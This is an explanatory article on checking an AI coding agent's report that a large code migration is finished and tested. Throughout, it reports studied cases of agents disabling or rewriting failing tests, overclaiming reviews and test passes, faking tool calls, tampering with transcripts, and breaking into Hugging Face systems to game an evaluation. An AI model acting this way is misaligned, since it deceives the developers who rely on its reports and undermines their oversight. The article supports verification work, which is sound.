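# Verifying an AI coding agent's report that a large code migration is finished and tested

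## What does an agent claim when it reports a migration finished?

Code migration means moving existing software to another language, framework, platform or build system while keeping what the software does the same. Companies migrate code to keep their systems secure and fast, or because their engineers no longer want to maintain the old technology. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual kinds of migration: moving to newer versions of the libraries a program relies on, to a different framework (the ready-made structure on which engineers build an application), to a newer version of the same language, such as from Java 8 to Java 17, or to a different operating system. Complete rewrites, such as from C to Rust, also count.

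Engineers used to migrate code by hand, with rule-based tools for the repetitive parts, and coding agents now do it too. A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits code, runs commands such as a compiler or a test, and uses the output to decide what to do next, without a person approving each step. When it stops, it writes a message to the person who set the task, such as "Migration complete, all 12,000 tests pass."

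The reviewer who receives that message can also consult the project's repository, which stores its files and keeps every saved version, or commit, under its own identifier. A diff lists each line that differs between two versions. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before being merged into the main version, and reviewers have traditionally read its diff.

A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the software and compare its results with the right answers. Each comparison is called an assertion. A test for a billing program might enter an order for three items at $4 each and assert that the invoice total is $12; any other total makes the test fail. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the test suite for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had 60,624 tests and 1,386,826 assertions on one platform, or about 23 assertions per test. Many projects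 also use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each submitted version on machines separate from the author's.

An agent also leaves a transcript and a work report. The transcript records the agent's messages, its commands and their output, in order. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats each checkable statement in such a report as a separate claim. The model writes every word of the report, whereas the command output in the transcript comes from the compiler or the test tool.

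### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose an agent has moved a billing program from Python to Rust. The tests work from outside, feeding orders into the finished program and checking the invoices that come out, so the same tests serve both versions. Anyone who takes "Migration complete, all 12,000 tests pass" at face value accepts five things:

1. The agent ran the tests.
2. They were the intended tests, and the agent neither skipped nor altered any.
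3. They passed on the version that the agent is delivering.
4. Rust has replaced the Python code everywhere the owner wanted it replaced.
5. The program behaves as it did before, including on inputs that no test covers.

The agent may not have meant to make the last of these claims, but an owner who moves paying customers onto the new program still relies on it.

An agent that reports a migration finished and tested is claiming, first, that the tests ran. Common test tools have a mode that lists the tests without running them. An agent that uses this mode by mistake sees "12,000 tests collected" and no errors, and reports a pass. That report is wrong even if the new program would pass every test. To check the claim, the reviewer needs the test tool's full output, including the command, the counts of passes and failures, and the running time. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran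 a code checker on 236 files but kept only one line of its output, which ended with the words "No fixes applied." The agent then told the user that everything was clean. The line showed only that the checker had run. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same line even when it reports problems.

The agent also claims that the tests it ran are the ones the owner had. Suppose one billing test fails only because the test machine is slow. The agent switches it off and writes an easier one, so the count stays at 12,000. The program is correct, but the suite is no longer the owner's. Agents have done worse by suppressing tests that failed because of the migration itself. In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) had that year's models upgrade Java projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. GPT-4.1 rewrote a failing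 test so that it silently skips itself on newer versions of Java.

A workflow may also skip tests openly, as part of its procedure. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a workflow in which several agents share a migration. By default, when a step exhausts its budget, the workflow defers the failing tests, drops them from later checks and lists them in a file. A later pass may therefore cover fewer tests than the original suite, and someone who read only a one-line report would not know this.

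The evidence here is a comparison with a baseline run of the test suite, recorded on the old code before the migration began. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) accepts a migrated Java project only if the names of its test methods match the originals and at least as many tests run as before. It requires both because a build setting can stop a test from running even when its name is still in the files.

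The version tested is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent runs the full suite on Tuesday and everything passes, then tidies some comments on Wednesday and submits that version. The edits do no harm, but the owner receives a version that was never tested. Yang and colleagues found real cases with worse results. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch (a parallel line of versions) from the one behind the pull request, so the pull request didn't change. Another reported a fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that showed an older commit, when the new build had not yet started. A reviewer can check this claim by confirming that the tests ran on the last commit in the pull request, or on the commit in production, using the commit identifiers.

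The agent could fail to replace the Python tax module by leaving it in place and writing a thin layer of Rust that forwards every request to it. All 12,000 tests would pass and every invoice would be right to the cent, but the owner would still have a Python program to maintain. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 whole-repository migrations, describes similar submissions in which new Rust code only calls the original C, and others in which the "new" file is the old C with a different file extension.

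An agent can also reach the same result by leaving out part of the work. In the sample of Yang and colleagues, one agent was asked to put a dropdown menu on a web page. It updated one form, got a successful build and reported "All changes are in place", although the page's separate inline controls still used the old text boxes. Evidence about replacement has to come from the code and from what the build compiles, because the program's behaviour cannot show it. For instance, compiled Java files carry a number for the Java version they target (52 for Java 8, 61 for Java 17), and Liu and colleagues check that the number is 61.

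The remaining claim is about behaviour. Python's whole-number division rounds down, while Rust's rounds towards zero. If the billing program splits a refund of 7 cents between two accounts by dividing −7 by 2, Python gives −4 and Rust gives −3. If the 12,000 tests contain only purchases, they all pass and no Python remains, but refunds are off by a cent. Hong and colleagues report a real difference this small in a library for reading data files that agents moved from Go to Zig. The original accepts a comma before the fractions of a second in a timestamp, but the migrated version treats such a timestamp as ordinary text.

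Code that nobody edited can also change its behaviour. Li and colleagues show a call to NumPy, a Python mathematics library, that keeps its name and usage but fails at run time after an upgrade from version 1 to version 2. A test may pass even though a fault occurs while it runs. In one *FreshBrew* project, the component that tracked shipments failed to load after the upgrade, but the application caught and logged the error, and the test passed. The agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, took the pass as final. The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from differential testing, which means running the old and new programs on the same inputs, including inputs outside the test suite, and comparing the outputs.

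Some of these claims are harder to verify than others. A good log can show whether the tests ran, which tests they were and on which version they passed, because these are facts about a single event. The claim that the migration is complete, meaning that the old code is gone from everywhere it should be, covers every file in the repository. The claim that behaviour is preserved covers every possible input, which is why Liu and colleagues say their own checks establish only approximate equivalence.

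### A migration starts with passing tests

When a customer complains about a wrong refund, an engineer can write a test that reproduces the problem and fails. After the bug is fixed, that test passes, and so do all the others. The switch from failing to passing helps someone checking the fix because it shows that the code changed and that the change corrected the behavior the customer complained about.

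A migration usually offers no such switch, because the old program already works. Liu and colleagues require the original code in their benchmark to build and pass its tests before anyone starts, since the task is not to repair it. The tests can therefore pass at the end even if the agent has done no work.

Hong and colleagues define O(R) as everything an outside observer can see of the program that a repository R builds: its output, exit codes and responses to requests. If A is the original repository and S the delivered one, behaviour is preserved when O(S) = O(A). A test suite is a finite selection of these observations, with the expected answers taken from the original. The original program therefore passes every test, however many are added, and an agent that returns A unchanged also scores 100%. Hong and colleagues call this evaluation failure "Blindness". To remedy it, they add a second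 condition that requires its own evidence: the new technology builds the delivered program, and the old technology is absent from both the repository and the build.

Migrations to a newer version of a language or platform are a partial exception, because the owner runs the tests on the new version, where the old code may well fail. May and colleagues chose their projects for that reason. But a pass on the new version is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old code may build there unchanged. May and colleagues began with 6,554 projects that built and passed their tests on Java 8. Only 1,746 of these failed to build on Java 17, while the other 4,808, nearly three quarters, built without any changes. And when the old code does fail, an agent can remove the failure by disabling the test.

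In a migration, the old program supplies the right answer for any input a reviewer tries. A bug fix has no such reference, because the old program is wrong on the point at issue and a person has to state the right answer. Testers call whatever distinguishes right output from wrong an oracle. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), which demonstrates its approach on a move from COBOL to Java, uses a "parity-as-oracle" design that accepts the migrated code only if it matches the legacy system's behaviour.

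This reference includes the old program's mistakes, so a port that corrects one will show up as a difference, and a person must decide whether to keep the correction. The old program must also still run. Hong and colleagues admitted only projects whose original they could build and run repeatedly. An owner who retires the old system as soon as the agent reports success loses the best way to check that report.

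### What size changes

Nobody needs to separate the five claims for a forty-line change, because most of the evidence fits on one screen. The reviewer reads the diff, sees that the old call is gone and the test files are unchanged, runs the suite, and thinks for a minute about odd inputs.

A large migration is too big for any reviewer to hold in mind. Hong and colleagues gave agents between 6 and 30 hours per task, on code of up to 358,000 lines. Sumner used agents to port Bun's 535,496 lines from one language to another in 11 days, and the diff added more than a million lines. Two files that each look reasonable may rest on incompatible assumptions, and a reviewer who reads them days apart is unlikely to notice. The transcript is no easier to take in, since it grows with every command the agents run.

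The agent does not see the whole change either. Yang and colleagues point out that when work spans several sessions, an agent starting a new session depends on records of what earlier sessions did. Its final report may therefore be partly a summary of earlier reports. For example, the "all 12,000 tests pass" in a final report may come from a note about a test run two days and many commits earlier.

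For these reasons, the work report tends to become the main account of what happened, and often the only one a developer reads before accepting the work. It is a weak basis for that decision, because Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled. Such claims often appear alongside real edits and test passes, which makes them hard to spot by tone or plausibility. Once accepted, they may also persist, because whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the agent's actions.

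Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the version it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For the billing program, an agent following that advice might write: "CI run 418 tested the last commit of this pull request with the same 12,000 tests as the baseline run. No tests failed or were skipped. The tax module is still in Python, behind a Rust wrapper. I have not compared refunds between the old and new programs." This is less welcome than "migration complete", but a reviewer can look up the run, open the tax module and try a refund. Yang and colleagues did not test whether reports in this form would change what readers accept.

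## How often are agents' reports of their own work wrong?

Published figures for how often AI agents misreport their own work range from 3% to 96%. The researchers counted different things under different conditions, and none measured large migrations. But several of the mistakes they found are likely in a migration, such as falsely claiming to have covered every file.

### Reports from everyday programming

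Yang and colleagues got the 37.24% figure from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents working in public repositories. They drew 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 work reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing.

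Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has reason to look for others in the same report. Yang and colleagues use the percentage to describe their sample, not to estimate the rate for all of SWE-chat. The records could not settle some claims, so the true share in the sample may be higher. Developers who agree to log their sessions publicly are also early adopters, and their agents' reports may differ from reports on a company's private code.

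To categorize false claims, Yang and colleagues used a different set of claims, which users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these. Of those, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation (such as a count), 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to more than one category.

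In one database migration, an agent overstated its success. The user wanted every table to have the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the software had created, rebuilt or recovered the table. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early whenever a table's key already combined several columns, so it would not restore any indexes missing from such a table.

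Another agent had to fix errors about missing database tables. It added calls meant to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine behind those calls discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The user found that the tables were still missing after restarting the server. When the agent that passed 225 tests pushed to the wrong branch, the user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next push didn't resolve them, and it eventually worked out that the pull request came from a contributor's fork.

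These are all mistakes that a user noticed and an agent conceded, so the 69.3% may not hold for false claims in general. For example, they would not include a gap in behaviour that nobody has run into yet. The two percentages also come from separate samples, so multiplying them would not give the share of reports that overstate success.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the pauses before a user's next message, so they do not measure the developer's own labour. They also start once the user has the report and count only work on the disputed claim, not on anything built on it in the meantime.

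In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes, and human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. This is a share of complaints, so it does not directly measure how many sessions or reports contain a false claim. The data also omit false reports that no developer challenged. The result is not independent of the work by Yang and colleagues, because some of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the admitted cases come from these same annotations.

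Tang and colleagues also found that complaints became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. That share may have grown only because other complaints fell faster, so the trend does not establish that agents are getting better at coding and worse at reporting. The rise is also not statistically significant within editor-based sessions or within command-line sessions taken alone.

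### Claims to have read every file

A program can check whether an agent has read a file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark built around this check. The paper defines an overclaim as a statement in the agent's final response that the agent's transcript contradicts.

The benchmark has five review assignments: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. The three code assignments contain between 100 and 221 files each. Every assignment fits in each commercial model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so these agents had room to read everything.

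For each file, the researchers listed the lines that appear in no other file in the assignment. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent used, so one such line returned by a search was enough, though a listing of the file's name was not. This standard is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

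Of 1,140 runs by twelve models, 67.9% left at least one file untouched. For each of these incomplete runs, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. The report claimed a full review in 52.8% of them, did not mention the untouched files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, ended with a misleading report.

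The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading report also varied by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, and in another 54 it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 had 61 incomplete runs, and all 36 of its misleading reports falsely claimed a full review. Other reports were honest, such as one from a run in which Opus 5 opened 87 of the 240 proofs and reported that the main gap in its review was the 113 unread proofs in the largest group.

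The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure the effect of the gaps. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The unread files probably explain the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but readers of their reports would know that some of the material was unchecked.

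Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it helps to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further agents that the main one starts and directs. In 1,200 additional runs with six models, they required delegation in half and forbade it in the other half. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Reports from agents with subagents were therefore more likely to be accurate overall, but when a review had missed files, these agents were even less likely to disclose it.

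These results come from demanding assignments. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with evidence scattered across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the assignments mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

### Claims of success after a failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents create, edit or improve other AI agents. The paper compares the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had run, delivered and received as feedback. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on creation tasks and 3 of 19 on optimization tasks, in which the agent tries to raise a working program's score.

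All nine of these reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This gives reviewers a reason to check reports that claim completion more closely, though 21 is a small sample and a report that claims less contains less that could be contradicted. In four of the six false creation reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program for repairing repositories produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

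Nine out of 61 is a lower rate than the other studies found, but the audit was strict about what it counted and did not treat a report as false just because the software failed on cases the agent had never seen. Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but the delivered software averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A report can therefore match its records even when the program mostly doesn't work.

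In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced a delivery, the delivered agent also reported results that its own logs or stored data contradicted. This defect in the product is separate from the nine false reports about building it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often failed runs end with a claim of success. In one benchmark, AI agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Of 1,730 failed runs, 35.6% ended with a message claiming something that had not happened, such as a refund that the database did not contain. The share was 45% for airline requests and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani suggests that such checks may suppress false claims of success, but only the telecom tasks had them,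 so other differences are hard to rule out.

On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents use code to operate email, payment and shopping apps and can record whether they succeeded. Agents reported success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o.

Developers also look for this behaviour, and describe their tests and findings in documents called system cards. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their 2026 cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. The quotations don't include rates, so they confirm that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

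### Why the percentages differ

| Study | What the percentage describes | Result | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% of 435 | Two authors compared claims with session records |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer objections that involve a false self-report | 22.58% of 16,118 | A language model classified episodes; people checked samples |
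| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% of 774 | A program measured coverage; a language model read the reports |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the agent's records contradict | 14.8% of 61 | The authors reviewed labels proposed with AI help |
| Advani, customer service | Failed runs that end with a claim of success | 35.6% of 1,730 | Text patterns sorted closing messages; a person checked 200 |
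| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs that recorded a success | 75.8% of 1,879 | A program compared the recorded status with test results |

The false-success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated over failed runs or all runs. Advani found 616 false successes in the customer-service benchmark, which is 35.6% of the failed runs but only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded.

A reviewer reading a report that claims success also needs to know how likely such a claim is to be false. If all 8,146 successful customer-service runs ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 success claims were false, or 7%. On a much harder task, where 80 of every 100 runs fail, agents that still claimed success after every successful run and in 35.6% of failures would make about 28 false claims and 20 true ones, so more than half of their success claims would be false. Without knowing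 how often agents fail at a particular kind of migration, a reviewer can't use a figure from another task to work out the chance that this report is wrong.

Migrations differ from these tasks in other ways, some of which could make false reports more likely and others less likely. A longer report gives an agent more opportunities to be wrong. The reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained about six checkable claims each, while a report on a port of several hundred thousand lines may contain dozens. But an agent that leaves a file out of a port may find that the program no longer builds, whereas one that skips a file in a review gets no error message. The net effect is unknown, so the figures are a reason to check a migration report, but not an estimate of how likely it is to be false.

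### Wrong inferences, omissions and invented actions

Many false claims are wrong conclusions that agents draw from work they actually did. In one of the SWE-chat cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup, and the plugin passed a test in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real service. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. A reviewer can tell from the transcript that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion, but someone has to run the program under the real conditions to find out whether the conclusion is false.

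A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. In OverclaimBench's release assignment, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A reviewer who only looks for false statements will accept this report. To find the omission, the reviewer needs a separate list of the work that the task called for.

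Agents sometimes report actions they never took. In the proof assignment, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 files and reported that it had read all of them in full. This kind of false claim is the easiest to catch, because a search of the transcript finds no trace of the other 239 files.

None of the five studies shows that an agent intended to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues defined an overclaim so that they would not have to judge intent. They also describe agents that certified a faulty proof after restating its faulty step in the correct form. They tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text. An agent's admission of a fault also doesn't prove that it knew about the fault when it made its report. In the case of the missing tables, the agent found the fault only when it went back to the code after the user complained.

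Carelessness is a less likely explanation for a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is therefore good evidence only if the agent could not alter it. For important claims, a log from a machine outside the agent's control is safer.

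### Does training reward the appearance of success?

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on tasks, where a human or automated grader scores its attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this stage may reward agents for appearing to have finished their work. A grader that sees only the final message cannot tell a complete review from a partial one that the agent describes as complete. It may even score an agent lower for admitting a gap, which would train the agent to leave such admissions out.

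They also describe how an agent could end up making false reports without any mistake by the grader. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. The difference appears only later, on long or tedious tasks such as a large migration, where doing the work takes a lot of effort and claiming to have done it still takes little.

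The most direct evidence that training can encourage false reports comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. In a related case cited by Yang and colleagues, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned in training to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. Other researchers found that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing the raters without a matching gain in correctness.

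This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the overclaims in these studies. Smyth and colleagues say they did not test the cause. Tang and colleagues mention reward signals only as one possible explanation for the trend in their data. They used a language model to assign causes from the logs, but it could not determine one in nearly half of the cases of inaccurate self-reporting.

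To reduce misreporting, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and in OverclaimBench their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The training evidently did not prevent this kind of misreporting. It may have reduced it, but there are no results for the same models without the extra training to compare against. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let the grader see the full transcript for one copy and only the final report for the other, and compare how accurately the two describe unfinished work.

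Rewarding accurate reports directly also has problems. Yang and colleagues point out that if training only penalises false claims, an agent can do well by claiming very little, even about work it has done. If the reward comes from an imperfect automated checker, such as their FaithDetector, the agent may learn to write false claims that the checker misses.

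## How can a reviewer establish that the tests ran?

Evidence that the tests ran can reach a reviewer in several forms, which differ in how much they rule out.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

| Evidence | What it rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the work report | Nothing | The agent may never have started the tests |
| A log pasted into the report | Very little | The agent may have written or shortened the log, or copied it from an earlier run |
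| The command and its output in the transcript | An invented run, provided the agent cannot edit the transcript | The agent may have changed the code afterwards, or the tests may pass only on its machine |
| A CI log that the agent cannot edit | An edited log, and a pass that depends on the agent's machine | The pull request may have changed the tests or the CI settings |
| The reviewer's own run from a clean checkout | CI settings that hide failures, and old results that CI reused | The agent may have weakened the tests, or written code that only fits them |
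| A signed record of the result, the test command and the code version | Later changes to the record, and its reuse for another version | The signer may have run the wrong tests |

A clean checkout is a fresh copy of one commit in an empty directory, with the dependencies installed from scratch. It lacks any file that the agent created but never committed, so tests that need such a file fail there. A signed record of the test run lets people who did not watch the run check it later, but it adds little for a reviewer who has just run the suite personally.

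An agent can report that the tests pass before running them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 40 small coding tasks and required a written report for each. In five of them, the agent's first command wrote both the program and a report that the tests passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed and the agent corrected all five reports, but a session that ended before the correction would have left only the false report.

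An agent may also be able to tamper with its transcript, as in the Hugging Face incident. Ghosh used a scripted agent to show that one edit to a transcript stored on the agent's own machine can hide earlier actions from a checker that reads it. Sonnet never touched its transcript in the 40 tasks, so the true rate of tampering on tasks like these is probably below 9%.

### What a signature on a test result proves

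A CI service can sign its results. A digital signature is a number computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Ghosh deleted four entries from a signed record of an agent's actions and adjusted the record's checksums to match, but verification still failed.

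The open-source project in-toto maintains a format for attestations, which are signed statements about software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that each statement has one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. A subject is the thing the statement describes, identified by a digest, a short code computed from its contents. The predicate type names the kind of statement, and the predicate holds the details. The DSSE standard specifies how to package the statement with its signature. Sigstore, a signing system, ties short-lived keys to people's existing identities and records the signatures in a log.

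The in-toto format for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and separate lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. In the billing program's record, the subject would be the last commit of the pull request, and the configuration would identify the test command and its settings. A skipped test doesn't belong on any of the three lists, so a reader can find it only by comparing the listed names with those from the baseline run.

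SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a related standard, covers how a program was built. Its provenance record links the program to its source, build service, settings and dependencies. *Kettle* (2026), for example, describes a build system that records digests of the source, the file listing exact dependency versions, and the compiler tools. SLSA also defines a signed summary of the level at which someone verified a program. Neither the provenance record nor the summary shows that any test ran. The owner of the billing program therefore needs the test record to establish that a commit passed its tests, and the provenance record to establish that the program on the server was built from that commit.

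A signature proves who vouched for a test result, but the result may still be worthless. If the agent's pull request can change the script that CI runs, the agent could cut the suite to ten easy tests, and the service would sign an accurate record of ten passes. The signature's value also depends on who can use the key. Ghosh kept the key out of the agent's reach but acknowledges that the signed records cannot prove this, so outsiders must trust Ghosh on this point. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating such records as proof that software meets its requirements.

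A genuine test record may also come from work other than the migration under review. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a deployment system that accepts a signed CI result only if it carries the identifier of the deployment under review and has not expired. Without those conditions, an agent could submit last week's passing result as evidence for code that has changed since.

### Checking the run

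The reviewer first checks that the tested commit is the one to be merged, whether the evidence is a CI log or a new run. Yang and colleagues apply a similar rule when judging agents' claims. They count a later check only if it concerns the same target, conditions and state, allowing for changes made in between.

Commit identifiers can differ for harmless reasons. Some CI services test a temporary merge of the pull request with the main branch, and some projects combine all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. Git also gives each commit a tree identifier computed from the contents of its files, so if two commits have the same tree identifier, their files are the same. If someone has changed the main branch since the test run, the merged version will have a different tree, and the suite should run again on that version.

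A reviewer can also check the exit status, a number that a program returns when it stops. Zero conventionally means success, and CI services use the status to mark a run as passed or failed. When several commands run in a chain, the shell normally returns the status of the last one, so a command that runs the tests and then displays a file reports success if the file exists, even if the tests failed. Passing the test output through a filter to shorten it can hide a failure in the same way.

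Ghosh's own scoring program made this mistake. It took the exit status of a whole chain of commands as the test result, so a failed test followed by a command that successfully displayed a file counted as a pass. Because of this and a second fault, the program missed four of the five premature reports described above.

Occasionally the test program returns the wrong exit status. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a fault in Catch2, a C++ test framework. A test program that stopped on an unexpected error normally returned 1, but it returned 0 when someone turned on reporting of successful assertions. The reviewer should therefore read the counts of passes and failures as well as the exit status.

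The counts also help to show whether the run was complete. A test tool may stop at the first failure, run out of time or crash halfway. A reviewer who sees 4,000 passes and no failures may not notice that tests are missing unless they know to expect 12,000. Gao also describes a helper script that could report "all tests clean" when npm, the tool it used to start the tests, was missing and no test had started.

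A complete list of passes may come from an earlier run, because many build tools reuse a result when they detect no relevant change. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) points out that reuse works only if the tool has a complete record of what each result depends on, and that this record is often wrong. A migration may change the compiler, libraries and build files together, so the reviewer should turn off reuse for the final run.

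The reviewer then lists every change to the test files and to the test runner and CI settings. Such changes are common and often legitimate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of coding agents' commits add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits. A changed test file is therefore a weak warning sign, and someone has to read the change.

If the tests work from outside the program, as the billing tests do, the reviewer can also restore the original test files and settings and run the tests on the new version. This isn't possible when the agent had to translate the tests into the new language, so the translated tests need their own review.

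A reviewer who looks only at the final files can miss temporary changes. Ghosh found three runs in which Sonnet altered a failing test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original with the next command. The pass in the transcript therefore came from the altered test rather than the owner's. Rerunning the tests on the delivered commit avoids this problem.

The last check is to make a test fail on purpose. In a temporary branch, the reviewer changes the expected total for three $4 items from $12 to $13 and starts CI. The run should fail and list that test as failed. If it passes, the runner may be skipping that directory, or CI may be set to continue after errors.

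A failing test checks only the suite and platform it runs in, so a project with several suites or platforms needs one for each. The Catch2 fault is a reason to add a crashing test too. The reviewer can also put a mistake in the new Rust code, such as adding a dollar to every invoice. If the tests still pass, they may be running against the old Python program. Mutation testing does this with many small faults.

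### Comparing the two lists of tests

Suppose that the old and new billing programs produce identical summaries: 12,000 tests, of which 11,970 passed, 30 were skipped and none failed. The reviewer exports the name and result of every test from both runs and matches them:

| Baseline run | New run | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 11,748 |
| Passed | Passed under a new name | 160 |
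| Passed | Skipped | 12 |
| Skipped | Passed | 12 |
| Skipped | Skipped | 18 |
| Passed | Missing | 50 |
| Not in the suite | Passed | 50 |

The totals match because 50 added tests offset 50 missing ones, and 12 tests that now run offset 12 that no longer do.

The agent renamed 160 tests by moving them to another folder, so the first comparison lists 160 tests as missing and another 160 as added. The reviewer matches each missing test to an added one by comparing their code, since a test with a similar name may have lost its assertions.

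Of the 50 missing tests, 38 called Python functions that no longer exist, and the owner had agreed to drop those tests. The other 12 tested refunds, and the agent does not mention them in its report. They may have been the only tests that would catch a refund off by a cent.

The 12 newly skipped tests need a file of exchange rates and skip themselves when they can't find it. The new build puts that file in a different folder. Currency conversion is therefore untested in the new program, though nobody tampered with anything. The 12 tests that now run were skipped before because they need a printer driver, which the new test machine has. The remaining 18 still lack the equipment they need, so they provide no evidence about either version.

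The 50 added tests also need checking, because the agent may have copied their expected answers from the new program's output. If the tests use only the program's external interface, the reviewer can run them on the old program, where they should also pass.

Of the 11,970 tests that passed on the old program, 11,908 passed again and the owner agreed to drop 38. That leaves 24 to resolve before anyone accepts "all tests pass". *MigrationBench*, by Liu and colleagues, requires test names to match and at least as many tests to run as before the migration. That rule would flag the missing refund tests. It would not flag the exchange-rate tests, because their names are still there and 12 other tests keep the count from falling. The reviewer therefore needs the result for each named test. In the Bun port, Sumner also checked for skipped tests by hand.

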